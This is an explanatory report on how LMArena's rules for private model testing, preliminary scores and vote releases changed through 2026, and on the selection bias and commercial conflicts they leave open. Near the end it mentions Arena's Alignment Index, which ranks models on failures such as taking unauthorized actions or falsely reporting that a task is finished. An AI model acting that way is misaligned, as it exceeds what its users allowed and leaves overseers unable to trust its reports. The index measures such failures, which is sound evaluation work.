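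### How Arena's policy changed

Arena dates its first policy on unreleased models to 1 March 2024. After the dispute over Llama 4 in April 2025, it promised to update its rules.

In May, replying to the audit, Arena announced a more specific plan. If more than ten models had been in private testing at the same time, it would mark the released model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. The rule would not have applied to a provider with ten variants, even though luck can add about 10 points to the score of the best of ten identical copies with 3,000 votes each.

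The mid-2025 revision of the policy introduced the public list of retired models, starting on 15 June, but didn't contain the mark. LMArena also committed to sharing all the votes behind the public leaderboard from 1 July, with the models' names, so that others could reproduce the scores.

The mark appeared on 18 September 2025 under the name "preliminary". It covers more cases than the May plan because it applies to any model that a provider tests anonymously and then releases, even if the provider tested only one variant. The mark stays until the model has "enough fresh votes", but Arena no longer specifies how many. If a model had 3,000 testing votes and Arena removed the mark after 1,000 fresh ones, three quarters of the selection bias would remain.

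By 30 April 2026, the policy also let providers publish a score shortly before a model's general release. To do this, a provider must make the model available in Arena's one-to-one chat, publicly commit to releasing it within two weeks of the score, and confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena marks the score preliminary until the official release. If the released model is different, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until Arena can retest it.

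The same version requires providers to keep a listed model available for at least 30 days. It also bars them from stopping a public model's test once it has begun, so Arena will publish the score even if it is poor.

The version online in late October 2026 keeps these rules and tightens the definition of a public model. A model offered through a company's own service now has to be available globally, and Arena lists a model only if it comes from the company that made it. The new version also drops a sentence that let providers choose a system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the visitor's question. A provider could have used such instructions to make its model friendlier on Arena than elsewhere, and the new version doesn't explicitly forbid this.

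| Rule | Mid-2025 | 30 April 2026 | Late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark on scores from private testing | None | "Preliminary" until enough fresh votes | Unchanged |
| Minimum availability of a listed model | Two weeks on Arena's site | 30 days | 30 days |
| Written confirmation that the models are identical | None | For early releases | For early releases |
| Stopping a public test | Not mentioned | Not allowed | Not allowed |
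| Provider's choice of system prompt | Not mentioned | Allowed | Not mentioned |
| Testing several private variants | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Release of votes | All those behind the public leaderboard | A fraction of the data | A fraction of the data |

Arena asks for the written confirmation only when a provider wants a score before a model's general release. If a company tests a model under a code name and then puts it on general release through its own service, Arena may count the testing votes towards the published score, but the policy doesn't require the company to confirm that the model hasn't changed. Arena also can't easily verify a confirmation for a closed model. Outsiders could compare the two versions of Llama 4 Maverick because Meta had let people download one of them.

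Providers may still test several variants, withdraw any of them and keep the results private, which is the central practice in the dispute. The ban on stopping public tests prevents a company from hiding a bad score for a released model, but the company can avoid the risk of such a score by choosing among its variants beforehand.

Arena no longer promises to release every vote behind the leaderboard, although the 2026 versions of its policy still state that anyone can audit the ranking with public data. LMArena's *Fueling the World’s Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform*, a funding announcement from January 2026, reports 50 million votes and 145,000 published battle records over the preceding months. The smaller figure may exclude votes released without conversations. Still, an outsider with only a fraction of the votes can test the method but cannot reproduce the scores.

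### The preliminary mark in practice

Arena's changelog mentions the preliminary mark only in the entry that introduced it. More than a year of later entries, up to 26 October 2026, include no record of a model receiving or losing the mark, so the changelog can't show how long marks lasted or how much scores moved in the meantime. Arena may still have used the mark, since it appears on the leaderboard itself and the changelog mostly lists new models.

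Arena could publish each model's score at launch and a second score based only on later votes. If providers chose models for their testing scores, luck should make the launch scores too high on average, while ordinary errors would cancel out over many models. Across 50 models with 3,000 votes in each period, the average difference would have a standard error of about 1.3 points, which is precise enough to detect a typical bias of 5 points. Arena wouldn't have to reveal anything about the hidden variants.

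The changelog records two revisions that resemble this. Arena added OpenAI's gpt-image-2 to its image leaderboards on 21 April 2026 and updated its score on 5 May. It said that the new score reflected "Arena's full user base" and that scores settle as more people use a model. The first score therefore seems to have come from a narrower group of users, but the entry includes neither score and doesn't mention the preliminary mark.

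In the other revision, on 12 July, Arena recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on its code, image, document and search leaderboards. It used only votes from 1 July onwards, though it had added the model in June. The revision shows that Arena can discard a model's early votes and publish a score from the later ones, which would be enough to remove the effect of luck in private testing from the score. The entry gives no reason for the change, so it isn't evidence of selection bias.

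### Which problems the rules address

Luck, copies, reused data and training to suit voters' taste each need a different kind of rule. The table includes one rule that neither side has adopted, which is to base the score only on fresh votes.

| Rule | Luck in private testing | Public copies | Reuse of old data | Voters' taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish every variant's score (critics) | Readers can correct for it | No effect | No effect | No effect |
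| Limit variants per launch (critics) | Reduces it | No effect | Gives heavy testers less data | Leaves fewer variants to choose from |
| Equal retirement and fairer sampling (critics) | Little effect | Little effect | Spreads the data more evenly | Makes access to training data less unequal |
| Preliminary mark (Arena) | Warns readers | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Identical models confirmed in writing (Arena) | No effect | No effect | No effect | Discourages special versions for Arena |
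| 30 days of availability (Arena) | Allows time for fresh votes | Makes copies slightly more costly | No effect | Lets others test the model elsewhere |
| No stopping public tests (Arena) | No effect | Prevents providers from pulling copies that do badly | No effect | No effect |
| Score from fresh votes only | Removes it | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Publishing every score and ignoring the testing votes both deal with luck, but they suit different readers. A score from fresh votes is fair without further calculation, so it suits readers who only look at the ranking. The full list also shows how hard a provider had to search for its winner. If 26 variants scored around 1,400 and one scored 1,433, a reader may doubt that the provider's next model will do as well, even if fresh votes confirm that this one is good.

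The preliminary mark does less than either. It is the same whether a model is the provider's only variant or the best of 27, so readers don't know how much to discount the score. It also disappears after a while, although votes from the testing period may still count toward the score. Kaggle has a stronger rule, which is to rank participants only on private data.

These rules do little to stop companies from tuning models to voters' tastes. The written confirmation would stop a company from showing voters a charming model and releasing a plainer one, as long as the company used the early-release route and kept its word. But the company could comply fully by releasing the charming model to everyone. The score would still overstate how useful the model is for other work, and disclosure rules can't fix that because the company would be hiding nothing.

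The rules also leave copies mostly unrestricted. Neither the critics' limit nor Arena's policy restricts the number of public entries, so a strict limit on private variants could make copies more common. A company with ten candidates and permission to test three privately could release the other seven as "preview" models and collect their scores in public. Those scores would be visible, which is the critics' main aim, but the company could still advertise only its best result.

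### Costs and ways around the rules

Permanent publication could discourage useful tests. A company may want to know whether people dislike an unusual model before attaching its name to it, but may decide not to test the model if a poor score will stay online forever. Competitors could also use a list of private tests to learn when a launch is near and how well development is going. Arena's visitors would also lose some chances to try models before anyone else, which Willison notes they enjoy.

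These drawbacks depend heavily on timing. If Arena published the hidden scores only after the provider had released a model, rivals would learn much less about the provider's plans. Arena could keep the code names, since readers need the scores and vote counts more than the identity of each variant. A provider that never released anything would have no published score to inflate, so its tests could remain private.

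Some companies already seem comfortable showing unfinished work. Arena's changelog lists four dated versions of Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 on the text leaderboard between 7 November 2025 and 14 January 2026, three of them labeled previews. Amazon had five versions of an "experimental" Nova chat model listed there between October and March. These entries don't show what either company tested privately, but they suggest that the prospect of a mediocre public score doesn't deter every provider.

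Strict rules could also lead providers to test their models elsewhere. Design Arena, a younger service that also ranks models by users' preferences, sells private evaluations to leading AI laboratories, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies for investors. Companies can also hire their own raters. This would reduce the inflation of Arena scores by luck, because a variant that won on another platform by chance would be scored on Arena only by new votes. But providers would still favor models that suit the taste of people who vote on such sites, and outsiders wouldn't know how many variants a provider had tried.

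A limit on variants would be easier to evade than a rule about votes. A provider could submit some of its candidates through a subsidiary or a business partner. Arena's restriction to first-party models makes this harder on the public leaderboard, but the policy doesn't apply the restriction to private tests. A provider could also claim that its variants belonged to different launches. Even an honest count of Meta's 27 variants would have required deciding which were candidates for which release.

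Arena could reduce this evasion by having each provider declare its affiliates and by counting all variants of the same base model together, but for closed models it would still have to rely on the provider's word. A provider could also put several variants behind one code name and switch between them, which no declaration would reveal. It would then have to estimate each variant's performance from the votes Arena shares. At the 20% share in the mid-2025 policy, a test with 3,000 votes would yield 600, or 60 for each of ten hidden variants. Each variant's score would have a standard error of about 45 points, so the provider could detect only very large differences.

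Using only fresh votes avoids most of these problems. Arena wouldn't have to count variants, define a launch or identify affiliates, because the earlier tests wouldn't affect the published score. The main drawback is delay, because fresh votes take time to collect and companies want a score on launch day. Arena could publish a preliminary score at launch, as it does now, and later replace it with one that leaves out the testing votes.

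### A business that ranks its customers

Arena began as a student project at Berkeley, and its operators announced in April 2025 that they were forming a company. LMArena promised then that its leaderboard would "never be biased towards (or against) any provider". It admitted it hadn't fully worked out a business model, but expected AI companies to want neutral evaluations to speed up their development.

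That September it launched a paid service called AI Evaluations. LMArena sells detailed analyses of how people judge a model, samples of the underlying feedback, and guaranteed delivery times for the results. Its customers include the laboratories that it ranks. The service grew very quickly:

| Date | Annualized revenue | Company valuation |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | $30 million | $1.7 billion |
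| June 2026 | $100 million | – |
| October 2026 | More than $100 million | $3.1 billion |

Annualized revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The June figure comes from the company's chief executive, Angelopoulos, in *$100M in eight months*. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that the revenue depends on how much customers use the service rather than on fixed subscriptions. The January and October figures are from *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026), which names Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures as the lead investors in the October round.

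This way of charging gives Arena a direct financial interest in the rules. Sacra reports that customers pay according to the number of battles, votes and prompts in their evaluations, so Arena earns more from a company that tests 27 variants than from one that tests three. If the limit that Singh and colleagues proposed in 2025 applied to paid tests, it would now reduce Arena's main source of income. Requiring every score to be published might also reduce that income, if it made laboratories more cautious.

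When LMArena launched the service, it committed to evaluating all models, whether commercial, open or unreleased, by the same method "with no preferential treatment", and to applying that method to public models regardless of any commercial interest. It also said it would keep the leaderboard free, publish important datasets, offer flexible prices to non-profit institutions and developers of open models, and always reserve a sizable part of its sampling for public and open-source models.

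These commitments mainly concern how Arena calculates a score, and nothing in the published rules suggests that a company can buy a higher score directly. They are less clear about who gets to test, how much and how quickly. A guaranteed delivery time means Arena has to collect votes on a paying customer's models by a deadline, presumably by showing them often enough. The public policy allows multiple variants only as far as capacity permits, with no explanation of how paid tests affect that capacity. One provider could therefore buy far more chances than another to find a high-scoring variant, even if Arena scores both providers' models by the same formula.

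Arena also has a strong commercial reason to stay neutral, as it has acknowledged. Laboratories pay for its data partly because the public trusts the ranking, and Arena could lose both that trust and the laboratories' business if favoritism were proven. But this incentive mostly discourages abuses that outsiders could discover. Generous rules for private testing don't look like favoritism if every customer can use them, and the customers who test most have little reason to complain.

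Arena now presents neutrality as its main purpose. *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, quotes Arena's October funding announcement, in which the company said that the world needs a neutral third party to check whether AI is safe in real use and behaves as people expect, and that it was beginning to fill this role. On the same day, Arena launched an Alignment Index, which ranks models on failures such as taking unauthorized actions or falsely reporting that a task is finished. OpenAI models took several of the top places. Laboratories may soon care as much about their position on this index as about their position on the original leaderboard, and they will want to test for it in advance.

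Arena could keep its paid service and make its neutrality easier to check by reporting each quarter how many private variants it tested for each provider, how many battles those variants used, and what share of those battles customers had paid for. Singh and colleagues asked for most of this before the paid service existed. Laboratories would find the same conflict of interest at Design Arena, whose annualized revenue Sacra estimates at $60 million in July 2026, mostly from contracts with the leading AI companies.
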